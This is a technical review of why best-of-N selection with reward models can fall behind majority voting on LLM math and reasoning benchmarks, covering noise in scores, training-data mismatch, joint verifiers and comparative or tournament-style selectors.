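With a well-chosen N, best-of-N comes close to the best possible guarantee if good responses aren't too rare, in a strict sense that Huang and colleagues define. *Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2025) considers problems with a single correct response, where $C$ is one divided by the probability of that response. The two versions of the coefficient are then equal, so the stricter condition adds nothing. In theory, best-of-N's only flaw on such problems is that it can draw too many samples. But the right number depends on the problem, and Huang and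 colleagues point out that it may be impossible to know in practice.

These worst-case results prove that harmful combinations of solver and reward model exist, but they don't establish whether actual reward models are like that. Huang and colleagues also ran experiments on GSM8K with a public reward model, OASST, and several solvers. As N grew, best-of-N accuracy rose and then fell, while the scores of the selected solutions kept rising.

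The experiment's most useful comparison is with a different rule that uses the same reward model. Instead of taking the highest score, this rule sets a threshold and picks solutions with a probability proportional to how far they score above it. However large N is, the rule can raise a solution's probability under the solver by at most a fixed factor. On the same tests, accuracy stayed roughly level at large N instead of falling. Since the solvers and the reward model were the same, this is good evidence that taking the maximum causes the decline on those tests. It doesn't show that the scores near the top were reliable, because the rule only limits the damage from bad scores. The user also has to tune how strict that limit is.

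Di and colleagues report a similar decline on AIME problems, where best-of-N accuracy tended to fall as the number of samples rose from 100 to 2,000. They generated answers with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a newer model than those in most direct comparisons with majority voting, and scored them with AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model specialised for mathematics. On MATH-500, with 500 samples, best-of-N accuracy was 83.6%, compared with 86.4% for majority voting.

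However, they averaged the scores of all solutions with the same answer, then chose the answer with the highest average. Averaging pulls the scores of common answers towards the middle, while an answer that occurs once keeps its single, possibly extreme, score. Their version may therefore favour rare answers more than ordinary best-of-N does.

### Scores measured on real problems

Rakhsha and colleagues compared the reward scores of correct and incorrect solutions to a real question, number 647 from the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro. They drew 1,400 solutions from Qwen2.5-3B and scored them with ArmoRM. The solver was right 30% of the time on this question, and best-of-N accuracy stayed below 80% even at large N. Correct solutions tended to score higher, but the two distributions overlapped.

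If accuracy settled at 80%, the odds of a correct answer would be 4 to 1 among the highest-scored solutions, compared with 3 to 7 among all solutions. By the formula for the limit, a correct solution would then be about nine times as likely as a wrong one to get one of these top scores. So on this question the reward model is still informative among the top scores, but not informative enough, and its curve levels off rather than declining.

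The far end of the curve depends on a few top-scored solutions, as it does with any stored pool. We can therefore use the 1,400 solutions to show that the distributions overlap, but not to determine where the curve ends.

To see how common such uncertain outcomes are, Rakhsha and colleagues estimated the success rate of best-of-64 on 500 questions from the same source. On about 175 of them, it was between 10% and 90%. For roughly a third of the questions, then, the outcome depended on which 64 solutions the solver happened to write. (Their own selection rule exploits this by looking for the answer that best-of-N would return most often.)

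A vote among 64 solutions is usually much steadier, because it depends on all of them instead of one. This helps only when the most common answer is right, but then even a small lead over the other answers makes the vote almost certain to be correct. Best-of-N can't do this, because it returns only the highest-scoring solution, which may be correct in, say, 70% of groups of 64.

Top precision can also vary greatly between subjects. Iyengar chose among solutions by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct using a score from the Weaver project that combines many judges and reward models. With 4 to 64 samples, the highest-scoring solution was correct on 86% to 93% of MATH-500 problems. On GPQA, a science test, it was correct on about 43%, while a random pick from the solutions that a single judge had accepted was correct on 46% to 49%.

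Predicting a best-of-N curve from measured scores is difficult for the same reason that the curve can fall. Iyengar tried it on the software issues by fitting the distributions to a few attempts at each issue. Replacing the measured upper ends of the distributions with those of a normal curve changed the forecast from 5 points too high to 7 points too low. Extending the early part of the curve with a simple power law was more accurate on average than the formula.

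### What the formula leaves open

For independent solutions, Iyengar's formula is a mathematical identity, so no experiment could refute it. It shows what must be true of the scores whenever best-of-N declines, but not why a reward model would produce such scores. Looking at the top-scored solutions to many problems doesn't help much either, because the share of them that are correct is the best-of-N accuracy.

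Random error is the simplest candidate for a cause. Gao and colleagues considered a score that equals true quality plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. The expected quality of a response with a given score then rises in a straight line, with slope

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})+\operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})} .$$

If quality and noise have equal variance, each extra point of score brings half a point of quality. Quality then rises more slowly than the score, but more selection never lowers it. Gao and colleagues' curves did fall, so they concluded that the noise must have some other distribution or that another effect was involved.

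For right and wrong answers, the formula's result depends heavily on the shape of the noise. Suppose the solver is again right 40% of the time, every wrong solution's score is pure noise, and every correct solution's score is the same kind of noise plus one point.

- With normal noise of any size, accuracy rises towards 100%.
- With noise whose density falls off exponentially, halving every 0.7 points, accuracy rises and levels off at 64%.
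- With noise whose density falls off only as a power of the score, an extra point makes no difference far enough out. Accuracy rises at first and then sinks back to 40%.

So unusually heavy-tailed noise can make best-of-N accuracy decline without any systematic misjudgement. But it can't take accuracy below that of a single attempt, at least when the noise's density keeps falling towards the top of the scale. Accuracy can fall that low only if wrong solutions are more common among the highest scores than among all solutions, as in the three-level example. The 32-sample averages that Montgomery and colleagues report were still 2 to 12 points above a single attempt, so noise alone could explain them. But because these are averages, best-of-N could still have fallen below a single attempt on some problems.

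The training method partly explains why a reward model can still give some wrong solutions its highest scores. The usual loss is an average over pairs of solutions, so rare mistakes barely change it. If the wrong solution scores five points higher in one pair out of 700, that pair's penalty of about 5 adds only 0.007 to the loss. But such a mistake matters a great deal when best-of-N picks the highest-scoring of hundreds of solutions. Lightman and colleagues labelled high-scoring wrong solutions, which may have helped their process reward model for this reason, though the model differed from ordinary reward models in other ways.

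*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) raises a different objection to pairwise training. It teaches a model which of two responses is better but not whether either is acceptable, so best-of-N may return the least bad of many poor responses. In the paper's experiments, the number of unacceptable responses that passed as good more than doubled as the number of samples rose from 1 to 32. This is a reason not to treat a high score as a sign of a correct answer, but it doesn't explain why best-of-N loses accuracy. The lack of a fixed zero point shifts all the scores for a problem equally, so their order and best-of-N's choice stay the same.

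Gao and colleagues themselves mainly blame unfamiliar responses. Stronger selection favours responses unlike those the reward model saw in training, for which higher scores may no longer mean higher quality. In their example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Di and colleagues similarly argue that responses the solver seldom writes are also rare in the training data, so the reward model has had little chance to learn how good they are.

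## The second explanation: the reward model was trained on other solutions

A reward model is trained on one set of solutions and then scores another, so features associated with correct solutions in training may be associated with wrong ones in use. Toshniwal and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B did slightly worse than the majority vote among 64 solutions by QwQ-32B. They attribute this to "distribution mismatch" between the reward model's training data and the solutions it scored. They don't say which difference mattered, and they didn't test the idea, for example by retraining the reward model on QwQ-32B's solutions.

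The reward model's developers described it in September 2024, and QwQ-32B appeared in March 2025, so the reward model can't have been trained on that solver's work. But Toshniwal and colleagues removed the most obvious difference by giving every selection method short summaries instead of QwQ-32B's long reasoning. In early trials, they got slightly better results from fresh summaries by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a chat model of the same generation as the reward model. The text was therefore probably similar in length and style to what the reward model was trained on. Condensing a long and uncertain derivation can also make it look orderly, so a summary may hide signs of trouble.

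### Four kinds of mismatch

"Distribution mismatch" can mean at least four things, and each could give wrong solutions very high scores in its own way.

A reward model trained on one solver's solutions of a few hundred tokens may have to score a different solver's reasoning that runs to thousands. If it learned to reward length, as in Gao and colleagues' example, it would give its highest scores to the longest solutions, which a reasoning model may write when it can't find the answer.

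*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports an effect of this kind for two process reward models, each with 8 billion parameters. One was trained on responses averaging 237 tokens, the other on responses averaging 333. With the same search budget, the search guided by the second model produced nearly twice as many tokens. A reward model can develop a length bias even when its developers try to prevent it. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small scorers for image descriptions on pairs of texts, and two thirds of the pairs matched exactly in length. On one group of test questions, the scorer built on a model with 2 billion parameters tended to give higher scores to short responses (a correlation of −0.57 between score and length), while the one built on a model with 8 billion tended to give higher scores to long ones (+0.44).

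**Harder problems.** A reward model that can't follow the mathematics has to rely on surface cues, such as a tidy final answer, which wrong solutions can share. Even if the reward model is as good as before at separating correct solutions from wrong ones, fewer of its top-scored solutions will be correct on harder problems. Suppose a correct solution is nine times as likely as a wrong one to get a top score. If the solver is right 30% of the time, about 80% of the top-scored solutions are correct. If it is right 5% of the time, only 32% are. Majority voting also gets worse, because an answer with a 5% share is seldom the most common. Harder problems therefore needn't favor voting, and in the experiments so far, reward models mostly did best relative to voting where voting did badly.

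A reward model may be trained to predict something other than correctness. One trained on readers' preferences may reward clear formatting and a confident tone, so a polished wrong solution can outscore a correct but untidy one. Labels for individual steps can also be wrong. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) combines two automatic ways to label steps. In one, a language model judges each step. The other has a model complete the solution many times from that step and counts how many completions reach the right answer. That count depends on the model writing the completions, because a strong model may recover from a mistake, so that the faulty step gets a good label.

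A reward model trained on weak solvers' solutions can learn to lower the score for their arithmetic slips and contradictions. A stronger solver's wrong solution may have neither fault and fail because of one unjustified assumption near the start. If the reward model misses that assumption, it scores the solution as high as a correct one.

### A verifier that had seen its solver's work

Montgomery and colleagues removed much of the mismatch in their experiment. They trained the verifier on solutions from ten models: DeepSeek-R1, the six smaller models distilled from it (trained to imitate its solutions), DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview and two versions of QwQ-32B. The distilled models include the main solver and the three smaller solvers in the later tests, so the verifier was trained on roughly 11,000 solutions from each solver it would later score. The labels and format also matched its later task,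 because it was trained on whether final answers were correct, and the long reasoning was left out in both training and testing. Best-of-N selection still trailed the vote on both years of the AIME.

The result on GPQA, the science test, is also evidence against this explanation. The verifier had trained only on mathematics, so a mismatch in subject should have hurt it most there, yet it matched the vote. Best-of-N with the verifier scored 7.0 points higher than a single attempt on GPQA, but only 2.0 points higher on LiveBench Math, a test in the verifier's own subject. Its gain on the AIME was even larger, and it trailed there only because the vote gained more.

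These results don't rule out a mismatch in difficulty. The training problems ranged from Chinese school exams to olympiads, and the researchers had discarded every problem that none of the ten models solved. Many AIME problems may therefore have been harder than the typical training problem. The verifier may also be too small to check AIME solutions, whatever data it was trained on. Researchers could test these two possibilities separately by adding harder training problems and by training a larger verifier on the same solutions.

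The comparisons used in training may have created a less obvious mismatch. Each training problem came with one solution from each of ten models, so the loss always compared correct and wrong solutions from different models. DeepSeek-R1 is presumably right more often than a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters, so a verifier could lower its training loss by recognising which model wrote a solution. That skill is useless when a single solver has written all 128 candidates. Montgomery and colleagues didn't test for this shortcut, but a reward model for images did learn a very similar one.

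### Learning the author instead of the quality

Li and colleagues built scorers from Qwen3-VL, a model that reads both images and text. They left the model unchanged and trained only a linear formula that turns its internal state into a score. They trained one of these scorers on pairs of descriptions of the same image, with the human's description marked as better and a model's marked as worse.

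On a benchmark where the scorer had to pick the better of two responses, it was right 36% of the time, which is worse than chance. Li and colleagues also had it choose among 16 descriptions of an image, all written by the same model, and measured how often the chosen description mentioned an object that wasn't there. They ran this test with two sets of images and two models writing the descriptions. The figures are percentages, and lower is better.

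| Images and writer | Random choice | Scorer's choice |
|---|---|---|
| First set, 2B model | 37.0 | 42.2 |
| First set, 8B model | 38.4 | 43.2 |
| Second set, 2B model | 40.6 | 41.4 |
| Second set, 8B model | 40.2 | 42.2 |

The differences on the second set are small for 500 images, but all four are in the same direction. Li and colleagues conclude that the scorer had learned to tell a human author from a model. This was enough to succeed in training, but when a model has written every candidate, the score can only rank them by how human they look.

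They also tried the opposite and trained a scorer on the model's own candidates. Programs labelled the candidates as right or wrong, which produced 3,462 training pairs. The descriptions the retrained scorer chose included absent objects 5.1 percentage points less often than those the model produced by always taking the most likely token. On a set of images left out of training, the improvement was 4.1 points. Earlier scorers, trained on human descriptions with deliberately inserted errors, had brought no such improvement. The retrained scorer's gain may be narrower than it looks, because the same program supplied the labels and graded the descriptions. On the benchmark VL-RewardBench, the retrained scorer reached 61.5%, while two of the earlier ones had reached 66.9% and 68.2%.

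So matching a scorer's training to its use can matter a great deal for descriptions, where no vote is possible. For questions with a definite answer, though, the retrained scorer chose no better than an earlier one. The earlier scorers trailed the vote by 1.4 to 3.8 points on two sets of visual questions, so retraining apparently left most of that gap in place. On another 500 questions, where the 8B model was often confidently wrong, two of the earlier scorers beat the vote by 7.2 and 10.8 points. Their training hadn't changed, but the vote was less reliable on these questions. All these comparisons use 16 samples, so they don't show how the gap changes with N.

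### Do stronger solvers make more convincing mistakes?

Iyengar measured how often verifiers accept wrong solutions from weak and strong solvers. For programming, the verifier was a basic set of tests, and a more thorough set determined whether a program was correct. The basic tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Across 17 models, this share had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the solver's accuracy on a single attempt. On a second programming benchmark, with ten models, the correlation was 0.95. A likely reason is that a strong model's wrong programs fail on unusual inputs, which the basic tests don't cover.

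The same thing seemed to happen with reward models. Iyengar took scores from 19 of them for MATH-500 solutions by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and counted a solution as accepted if its score was above a fixed cut-off. For 16 of the 19, the 70B model's wrong solutions were accepted more often than the 8B model's. If solver size made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.4% of the time.

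But the larger solver's correct solutions also scored higher. Iyengar therefore set a separate cut-off for each solver so that 90% of its correct solutions passed. The larger solver's wrong solutions then passed more often for only 9 of the 19 reward models, about what chance would produce. Iyengar concludes that the effect comes from how the cut-off is calibrated. The reward models gave higher scores to the larger, stronger solver's solutions, whether correct or wrong, so a cut-off that suited the weaker solver was too lenient for the stronger one. Tests can't be adjusted this way, because a program either passes or fails.

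Best-of-N selection depends only on the order of the scores, so a general rise in scores can't make it less accurate. This result therefore weakens the case that convincing mistakes cause the trend, but it isn't conclusive. A cut-off that 90% of correct solutions pass lies near the bottom of their score range, while best-of-N at large budgets depends on the highest scores. The two solvers could look alike at that cut-off and still differ among their highest-scored 1% of solutions. Setting the cut-off so that only 1% of correct solutions pass would be a better test.

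Some wrong solutions are convincing to almost any judge. Iyengar also analysed the verdicts of eight language models on 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems. About half of the individual verdicts accepted the wrong answer as correct. If the judges' errors were independent, six or more of the eight would have accepted about 15% of the wrong answers. In fact, six or more accepted a third of them. The judges wrote verdicts instead of returning scores, so they weren't discriminative reward models. Still, errors that most judges share are unlikely to come from a peculiarity in one judge's training data.

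### Process reward models outside their training data

The result that best fits the mismatch explanation comes from finance. *Fin-PRM* (2025) compares a process reward model trained for financial reasoning with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, built for mathematics. On 1,000 questions from CFLUE, a test of financial knowledge, the mathematics model gained less and less as the number of samples grew and eventually fell behind majority voting. The finance model kept improving and was more than 5 points ahead of majority voting at 16 samples.

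The gap opened only for the model with unsuitable training, as we would expect if the mismatch were harmful. However, the two models differ in more than their training subject, since the finance model rates each solution as a whole as well as its steps. The result also concerns a change of subject, while Toshniwal, Montgomery and their colleagues report losses by mathematics scorers on mathematics.

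The same mathematics model did well on its own subject with a solver it presumably hadn't seen. The solver was the smallest model in the DeepSeek-R1 family, which appeared in January 2025, the same month the reward model was published. Kim and colleagues compared the reward model with a probe they had trained on that solver's solutions. With four samples, the two scorers were within half a point of each other on all five benchmarks. The table shows how many points each method gained between 4 and 64 samples.

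| Test | Majority vote | Probe | Process reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 2.7 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| OlympiadBench | 3.6 | 3.9 | 4.8 |
| AMC12 | 1.2 | 4.1 | 6.4 |
| AIME | 3.4 | 11.3 | 9.4 |
| Omni-MATH | 1.6 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| Average | 2.5 | 5.2 | 5.4 |

If unfamiliar solutions caused best-of-N to fall behind at large N, the probe should have gained more than the process reward model. It gained more on two benchmarks but less on the other three. The one-layer verifier gained only 3.0 points on average. The probe's gain differed more from the verifier's than from the process reward model's, even though the probe and the verifier had learned from the same solutions. However, the process reward model is far larger than the probe, and its size may have made up for its unfamiliarity with the solver.

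A solver can also score its own solutions. *Is PRM Necessary?* reports that this consistently improved the accuracy of QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, especially with many samples, while separate process reward models helped little or not at all. The result fits the mismatch explanation, because a solver's own solutions are written in a familiar style, but these solvers may also be better at mathematics than the separate scorers. Their judgements were still imprecise. On one Chinese olympiad problem, DeepSeek-R1 accepted 39 of its own solutions, but only 10 were correct. A model that makes a mistake while solving a problem may well overlook the same mistake when it checks the solution.

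*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) covers more solvers, testing several reward models on MATH500 solutions by six solvers, with 8 to 128 samples. The paper's own reward model had the highest average accuracy, slightly above that of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, whose developers had used many more step labels. A model trained on estimated step labels did much worse, which suggests that label quality matters. But the paper averages each model's accuracy over the five sample counts, which hides whether accuracy rises or falls with more samples. A model that scored 60, 62, 64, 66 and 68% would have the same average as one with those scores in reverse order.

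### Why a less accurate reward model is not enough

A mismatch can explain why the gap grows only if it lowers the reward model's accuracy more at large N than at small N. If it lowered accuracy by three points at every N from 4 to 128, majority voting would overtake the reward model sooner, but the gap would grow over that range just as fast as it would without the mismatch.

Some of that growth is automatic, because with one sample there is nothing to choose and even a useless reward model can't lower accuracy. The table shows how the loss in accuracy changes as more samples are drawn, using the earlier made-up scorer with equal spread and a solver that is again right 40% of the time. Correct solutions score one point higher on average than wrong ones before the mismatch and half a point higher after it. Accuracies are in percent.

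| N | One point apart | Half a point apart | Cost of the mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 2 | 52 | 47 | 5 |
| 10 | 75 | 59 | 16 |
| 100 | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 95 | 77 | 18 |

The loss in accuracy grows up to about 100 samples, the range that most experiments cover, so a mismatch that only blurs the scores could widen the gap between the vote and the reward model. But a small verifier or careless labels would blur the scores in the same way, so a widening gap is evidence that the scorer is weak, but little evidence of why. Accuracy also keeps rising in both columns. It would fall only if the mismatch lowered precision among the highest-scoring solutions, for example by giving a few unfamiliar wrong solutions extremely high scores.

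A direct test would train the same reward model twice, on the same problems and with the same number of solutions and the same kind of labels. One version would learn from the solver's own solutions and the other from solutions by different models. Both would then score the same new solutions by that solver. The quantity of interest is the difference between their slopes:

$$\big[A_{\text{own}}(128)-A_{\text{own}}(4)\big]-\big[A_{\text{other}}(128)-A_{\text{other}}(4)\big].$$

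Here $A_{\text{own}}$ is the best-of-N accuracy of the reward model version trained on the solver's own solutions, and $A_{\text{other}}$ is the accuracy of the version trained on other solutions. If $A_{\text{own}}$ keeps up with majority voting as N grows while $A_{\text{other}}$ falls behind, the mismatch explains the trend. If both fall behind at the same rate, the mismatch only lowers accuracy, and something else makes the gap grow. Further versions could change the difficulty of the training problems or the type of label, one at a time.

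The test would need many problems. If the two versions disagreed on a fifth of 500 problems, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy would be about 2 points at each budget. The standard error of the difference between their slopes would be about 2.8 points if the errors at the two budgets were independent, so an effect would have to be at least roughly 6 points to be convincing. Each version would also need several training runs, since the accuracy of Kim and colleagues' probe on AMC12 varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

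Training the reward model on the solver's own solutions might still leave the rarest mistakes uncorrected. If one solution in 700 is wrong but unusually convincing, the 14,336 solutions that Kim and colleagues used would include only about 20 such solutions. A later version of the reward model should therefore also be trained on the wrong solutions that an earlier version scored highest, as Lightman and colleagues did for their process reward model.

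## The third explanation: each solution is scored without sight of the others

A reward model can fall behind majority voting even if it was trained on its solver's own work and doesn't tend to overrate rare mistakes. It scores each solution using only the problem and that solution, so the score is the same whether the solution's answer occurs once in 100 samples or 60 times. Majority voting uses that count, which becomes more informative as more answers are sampled.

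The made-up scorer with equal spread isolates the effect, because a higher score from it always means a higher chance of being correct. The solver is again right 40% of the time. For the vote, suppose that 25% of solutions give the most common wrong answer and that the remaining wrong solutions all give different answers. Accuracies are in percent.

| N | Best-of-N | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
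| 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 52 | 40 |
| 10 | 75 | 72 |
| 100 | 90 | 97 |
| 1,000 | 95 | 100 |

The vote overtakes the scorer somewhere between 10 and 100 samples, although the scorer never gets worse. To see why, suppose we know the two shares, 40% and 25%, but not which of the two leading answers is correct. If one of them is $k$ votes ahead, the odds that it is correct are $(0.40/0.25)^k=1.6^k$ to 1. With 10 samples, the correct answer leads by 1.5 votes on average, so typical odds are 2 to 1. With 100 samples, the average lead is 15 votes and typical odds are more than 1,000 to 1.

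Best-of-N also gains from extra samples because the highest score rises, but it rises slowly, from about 2.1 with 10 samples to 3.2 with 100 and 4.0 with 1,000. A correct solution is about 5 times as likely as a wrong one to score 2.1, about 15 times as likely to score 3.2, and about 33 times as likely to score 4.0.

Scoring each solution in isolation can widen the gap between majority voting and best-of-N, but it can't by itself make best-of-N less accurate. The declines measured by Cobbe et al. and others must have an additional cause, such as wrong solutions with extreme scores.

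### When the count adds nothing, or misleads

In principle, a scorer could work out how common an answer is without seeing the other solutions. The vote count only estimates the solver's probability of giving that answer, which depends only on the problem and the answer. In practice, the scorer would have to predict what another model will write, and the easiest way to do that is to run the model many times. Majority voting estimates the probability from the samples already drawn, but the scorer sees only one of them at a time.

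A perfect scorer doesn't need this measurement, because best-of-N already reaches coverage. An imperfect scorer can also stay ahead of majority voting without it. The process reward model of Lightman and colleagues and the small probe of Kim and colleagues both scored solutions separately, and both increased their lead over majority voting as N grew.

The vote count misleads when the solver tends to repeat the same error, because more samples then add votes for the same wrong answer. *LLMs as a Jury* gives some evidence that this happens on hard problems. Its method picks the candidate answer that a panel of other models supports. On AIME 2024, this beat majority voting within a single model by 6.6 percentage points with 4 samples, 13.3 with 8 and 20.0 with 12, or two, four and six of the 30 problems. The correct answer was evidently among the samples, but the single model's majority vote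 often produced a different one. Part of the lead may reflect the panel's ability to solve problems that the single model couldn't.

### One verifier, trained on single solutions and on groups

Kim and colleagues tested the explanation directly. They built a small verifier that can read any number of solutions at once, then trained one version on single solutions and others on groups of 4, 16 and 64. The solver, the problems and the network design stayed the same.

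The verifier has a single transformer layer. Its input is the solver's internal state at each token of the final answers, so it doesn't read the reasoning itself, though the solver computed those states after writing the reasoning. (In early trials, a verifier that also read the reasoning tokens did worse on new problems.) In a transformer layer, each token collects information from other tokens as a weighted average, and an attention mask determines which tokens it may draw on. The layer uses three masks and learns how much weight to give each:

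- The full mask lets a token draw on every answer from every solution.
- The within-sequence mask limits it to its own solution.
- The equivalence mask limits it to solutions with the same answer, according to a program that checks whether two expressions are equal.

After this layer, the verifier also receives the share of solutions that end in the same answer, which is the vote count divided by N. A small network processes this share and adds the result to the answer's representation, from which the verifier calculates a score. Finally, the verifier averages the scores of all solutions with the same answer and converts the average into a probability that the answer is correct.

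When the group contains only one solution, there are no others for the masks to reveal, the share is always 1, and the averaging has no effect. The version trained on single solutions is the one-layer verifier that fell behind majority voting on MATH and OlympiadBench. The table compares it with the joint versions, with accuracies in percent and leads in percentage points.

| Test | Singly, N = 64 | Jointly, N = 64 | Lead at N = 4 | Lead at N = 16 | Lead at N = 64 |
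|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 72.5 | 76.1 | 0.6 | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 46.3 | 53.7 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 7.4 |
| AMC12 | 51.6 | 58.7 | −0.2 | 1.7 | 7.0 |
| AIME | 46.2 | 51.0 | 0.5 | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| Omni-MATH | 31.8 | 35.4 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 3.6 |

The explanation predicts this pattern. With four solutions, the other answers provide little information, and the versions score almost the same. From 16 solutions onwards, the joint version is ahead on every benchmark, and its lead grows by more than half on each between 16 and 64. It also beats majority voting on all five benchmarks, by 3 to 15 points. None of the other explanations has been tested under such well-controlled conditions.

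Kim and colleagues found similar gains with three other solvers at N = 64. On the AIME, the joint version led by 5.8 points with a distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model and by 8.1 points with Qwen3-1.7B. On MATH, accuracy with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct rose from 16.7% to 37.8%. That is still below the 45% that Bay and Yearick measured for majority voting with the same solver, though they sampled at a lower temperature.

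### Is the gain more than a learned vote?

The joint verifier might have learned only to combine its old score with the vote count. In that case, the experiment supports a narrow version of the explanation, in which scoring each solution separately leaves out only how many solutions agree. But if the verifier also gains from comparing the contents of different solutions, a vote count could not replace that comparison.

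Adding up the single version's scores for all solutions that reach the same answer recovers part of the gain without further training. The joint version still beats this fixed rule by 1.6 to 5.5 points at N = 64. It has therefore learned something better than the rule, but that could be a better way to weigh the number of solutions that reach each answer.

Kim and colleagues also removed the masks one at a time in a different setting, where the verifier judges the intermediate answers that a solver reaches while still reasoning. They used 16 solutions to each AIME problem. The table shows the scores' AUROC, which is again the chance that a correct answer outscores a wrong one, and their Brier score, which is the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better.

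| Version | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| All masks | 0.953 | 0.038 |
| Without the full mask | 0.953 | 0.040 |
| Without the equivalence mask | 0.922 | 0.045 |
| Without the within-sequence mask | 0.945 | 0.048 |
| Trained on single solutions | 0.906 | 0.064 |

Removing the full mask, the only one that lets a solution's score depend on solutions with different answers, changes almost nothing. Removing the equivalence mask eliminates about two thirds of the joint version's advantage in AUROC. This suggests that agreement is the main source of the gain. But the test doesn't include best-of-N accuracy, which depends on the highest scores much more than AUROC does.

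A further test seems to point the other way. On Omni-MATH, Kim and colleagues used a coin flip in place of the program that matches answers, and retrained the verifier on this random signal. They also left out the final averaging, which by itself lowered accuracy from 35.6% to 34.8%. With the coin flip, the verifier still reached 33.6%, while the vote fell to 24.6%, about the accuracy of a single attempt.

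This shows that the verifier doesn't need to be given information about which answers match. Agreement may still matter, because the full mask lets the network compare the answers' internal states and find the matches itself. The 33.6% result is also not a clear success, because it is 1.8 points above the version trained on single solutions, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between training runs, and level with the probe, which scores each solution in isolation. A more decisive test would give the single-solution version the share of matching answers as its only extra input. If its accuracy then equalled the joint version's, the gain would come entirely from a learned vote.

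### Language models that compare solutions

A generative selector is a language model that reads several solutions in one prompt, discusses them in text and names the best, so it can compare the reasoning itself. The method that Toshniwal and colleagues call GenSelect prompts the model to group the solutions by final answer, explain why the answers conflict, discard solutions with clear errors and compare the rest.

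QwQ-32B judged its own 64 solutions to each of the 256 competition problems. Ordinary majority voting chose the right answer on 68.4% of problems. When the model judged each solution separately, as correct or not, the selected answers were right on 69.1%. When it compared solutions in groups, accuracy was 72.1%. Repeating the whole comparison eight times and voting among the selected answers raised this to 73.4%.

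The judge and the solutions were the same in both conditions, so the three-point difference, about eight problems, is due to how the solutions were presented to the judge or to the wording of the prompt. If the two methods disagreed on a tenth of the problems, the standard error would be 2 points, so the result is weak evidence at best.

*AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues, 2025) describes the models that won a competition with 50 olympiad-level problems. It too reports that comparing solutions worked much better in early experiments than judging each in isolation, but it gives no figures. Several people worked on both papers, so this isn't independent confirmation. The team then trained its own selectors on about 565,000 examples in which QwQ-32B had picked a correct solution from a group of correct and incorrect ones, but left the selectors out of the competition entry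 because of time limits.

Comparison may help because it shows the judge where to look for an error. Guan and Du (2026) give an example in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, where the numbers 1 to 7 must be arranged in a circle so that no two neighbours have a product above 20. Two solutions follow the same reasoning until one fixes the position of the 7 and gets 8 arrangements, while the other allows for all seven positions and gets 56. The correct answer is 56 because rotations count as different arrangements. The first solution looks sound when read alone, but the missing factor of seven is obvious when the two are read together, and four of the five judges in the example preferred the correct solution.

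Guan and Du also compared the two ways of judging more systematically. Each of their judges checks one aspect of a solution, such as its logic or its use of units. In one condition the judges approve or reject each of eight solutions separately, and in the other they choose between two at a time. Pairwise judging was compared with separate approval, majority voting and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a discriminative reward model. It had the best result in 14 of 15 combinations of three solvers and five sets of tasks, which included competition mathematics and chess.

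Two of the solvers, Gemini-3.1-Pro and GPT-5.2, are much newer than those in most of the other experiments. Pairwise judging also took more work, since seven matches in both orders require 14 readings per judge, compared with eight for separate approval. The experiment used only eight solutions throughout, so it can't show whether the advantage grows with N.

A judge may beat the vote by solving the question itself instead of assessing the candidates. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a study of questions about videos, points out that a strong judge can do this and then pick the candidate that matches its own answer. This could have helped Guan and Du's judge, GPT-5-mini, when the solver was the small model Qwen3-8B. It can't account for GenSelect's result, because QwQ-32B was both solver and judge there, and it got only 60.0% of the problems right with a single attempt.

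### How a knockout tournament works

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so a selector may have to compare a large pool of solutions in stages. In a knockout tournament, the selector compares small groups and advances the winner of each until one solution remains. With 64 solutions, comparing pairs takes 63 comparisons over six rounds, while comparing groups of up to 16 takes five comparisons over two rounds.

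Suppose a share $p$ of the solutions is correct, and the judge prefers the correct solution with probability $q$ when a pair contains one of each kind. After one round of pairs, the expected share of correct solutions is

$$p'=p^2+2p(1-p)\,q=p+p(1-p)(2q-1).$$

This is the earlier formula for best-of-N with two samples, applied once per round. If $q$ is above one half, the share rises every round. With $p$ = 40% and a judge that is right on only 60% of mixed pairs, the share rises to 45% after one round and 69% after six. So a weak judge can raise the share a lot when there are many samples, as long as $q$ stays the same from round to round.

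That condition matters because a tournament adds nothing to an ordinary reward model, which gives each solution a fixed score. The top scorer wins all its matches, so the result is the same as best-of-N. Wrong solutions that survive the early rounds are also likely to be the convincing ones, which lowers $q$ in the later rounds. The tournament helps only if the judge's mistakes differ from match to match, or if comparing solutions lets the judge detect something it would miss in a single solution.

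In the version of the scheme that *Joint Consistency* (2026) describes, the judge compares only solutions with different answers, since comparing solutions with the same answer can't affect the result. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) has the judge repeat each comparison and takes the majority verdict, which reduces random errors. It also offers a round-robin, in which every solution is compared with every other and the results are summarised as chess-style ratings, but this takes 2,016 comparisons for 64 solutions. In *PairJudge RM*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained a model specifically to judge pairs. On the harder half of the problems, it was 40% to 60% more accurate than the baseline reward models. This is a relative increase, so a rise from 10% to 15% would count as 50%.

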